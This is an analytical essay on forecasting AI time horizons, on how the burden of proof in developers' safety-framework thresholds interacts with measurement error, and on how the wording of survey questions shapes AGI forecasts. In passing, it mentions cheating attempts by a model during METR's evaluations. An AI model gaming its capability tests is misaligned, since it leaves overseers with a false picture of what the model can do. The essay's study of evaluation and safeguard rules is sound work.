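Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to time horizons if companies could no longer expand their computing as fast. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these assumptions imply

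growth rate of horizon = c · growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

Suppose a threshold would be reached at time T on the current trend, but growth drops to a fraction f of its old rate at an earlier time t. The remaining wait of T − t becomes (T − t)/f, so the delay is (T − t)(1/f − 1). A threshold reached before the slowdown isn't delayed. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a threshold expected at the start of 2029 is reached at the start of 2030, and one expected at the start of 2032 is reached at the start of 2036.

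Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and their forecast for reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay was seven years, because that threshold is further off and more of the time before it falls in the period of slower growth.

A test of the model used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models that each use the same algorithms at different sizes. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for that flattening increased the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so a small departure from a straight line greatly changes forecasts that extend beyond the data.

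Faster recent growth has the opposite effect. The long-run trend puts the one-month horizon in 2029, after the projected slowdown in compute growth begins, but the trend since 2023 puts it in June 2027, before the slowdown. The conclusion that the slowdown will delay this threshold by years therefore holds only under the long-run trend.

The assumption that progress depends only on compute is also in doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and that METR estimates about 80% of it came from the use of AI. If that is right, AI labour can speed up progress even when training compute doesn't grow faster, a possibility that the model of Whitfill and colleagues excludes. They acknowledge that their forecasts hold only until a software explosion begins, if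 one does.

### Who has to prove what

Under their safety frameworks, developers use capability measurements to decide on safeguards. Some rules take effect when the evidence shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, and others when the developer can't rule out that it has. Near the threshold, the same evidence can trigger one kind of rule but not the other.

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities, and that it had paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. A rule that required a pause only after a model was found to have reached the level would have allowed the work to continue for another 25 days.

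The size of the gap between such rules depends on the measurement error. If an estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s on the natural-log scale, and K is the threshold, then

- proof with 95% confidence requires an estimate of at least K · e^(1.645s)
- ruling the threshold out with 95% confidence requires an estimate below K · e^(−1.645s)

Estimates between these two values neither prove nor rule out that the model has passed the threshold.

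Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research is one such case. If this means a doubling in the pace of progress, K is 2. METR's benchmark estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to an s of about 0.16.

| Safeguards apply if… | Smallest estimate that triggers them | Does 1.9 trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled, with 95% confidence | 2.6 | No |
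| The pace has more likely than not doubled | 2.0 | No |
| The developer can't rule out a doubling with 95% confidence | 1.54 | Yes |

Halving the measurement error would bring the boundaries closer together, to 2.3 and 1.75, and an estimate of 1.9 would still be between them. METR's overall judgement is less precise than its benchmark interval, since METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If that range has an 80% chance of including the true figure, the boundaries are at about 3.4 and 1.2.

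The estimate also depends on which models and which sources of acceleration are included. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Counting only the acceleration due to AI, which METR puts at 80% of the total, lowers 1.9 to about 1.7. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would make the recent acceleration smaller.

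Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, judging by METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy. thezvi quotes this view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that, six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Because that figure is only a lower limit, it could fit with Anthropic having crossed the threshold or not. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before its release, but says the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

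The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the burden of proof. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. On the same evidence, the model would have crossed a threshold defined as significant help to such attackers.

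One reason to prefer the precautionary rule is that missing safeguards may cause much larger losses than unnecessary ones. If unnecessary safeguards cause a loss c and missing safeguards cause a loss L, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of having passed the threshold is above c/(c + L). If L is 19 times c, that probability is 5%. The precautionary rule also gives developers a reason to measure carefully, because showing that a model is below the threshold can free them from safeguards they don't need. If safeguards were required only after proof that the threshold had been passed, a developer could postpone them by measuring less carefully.

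However, very poor measurements make the precautionary rule almost impossible to satisfy. If the cheating attempts are left out, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 11,400 hours, so no one could rule out a horizon of several years of full-time work. METR still concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, so the verdict doesn't depend on how METR scores cheating, though it does depend on test results that OpenAI supplied.

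### Surveys in which the definition is the threshold

In surveys about general AI, the wording of the question sets the threshold. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts. The respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

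The 69-year gap is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions are also about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Respondents may picture a job as more than a list of tasks, or may think harder about obstacles when they imagine a whole profession disappearing. The claim that researchers expect full automation this century is true only under the task wording.

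Conditional dates can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which makes it less likely than not by that date. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since the system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

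In July 2026, forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each definition is a list of tests that a single system must pass, so each date depends on when a system can pass the hardest test. The list for the later date includes a robotics test, assembling a model car from written instructions. Faster progress in software could therefore bring the earlier date forward and leave the later one almost unchanged, even if the forecasters all agreed about software.

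Resolved forecasts show that experts often underestimate progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert forecasts substantially slower progress than is occurring. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, a range entirely below METR's interval for Anthropic. But Naam finds that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI systems could complete by now.

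Correcting every date by the average error on benchmarks would be a mistake, because benchmarks mostly measure work that a program can score, while the thresholds for AGI and full automation also include work that is slow or difficult to judge. Resolved questions are also a biased sample. A question that asks when something will happen resolves early only if it happens early, so scoring only resolved questions will make forecasters look too cautious even if their probabilities are right. A fair test has to include every forecast whose deadline has passed, whether or not the event happened.
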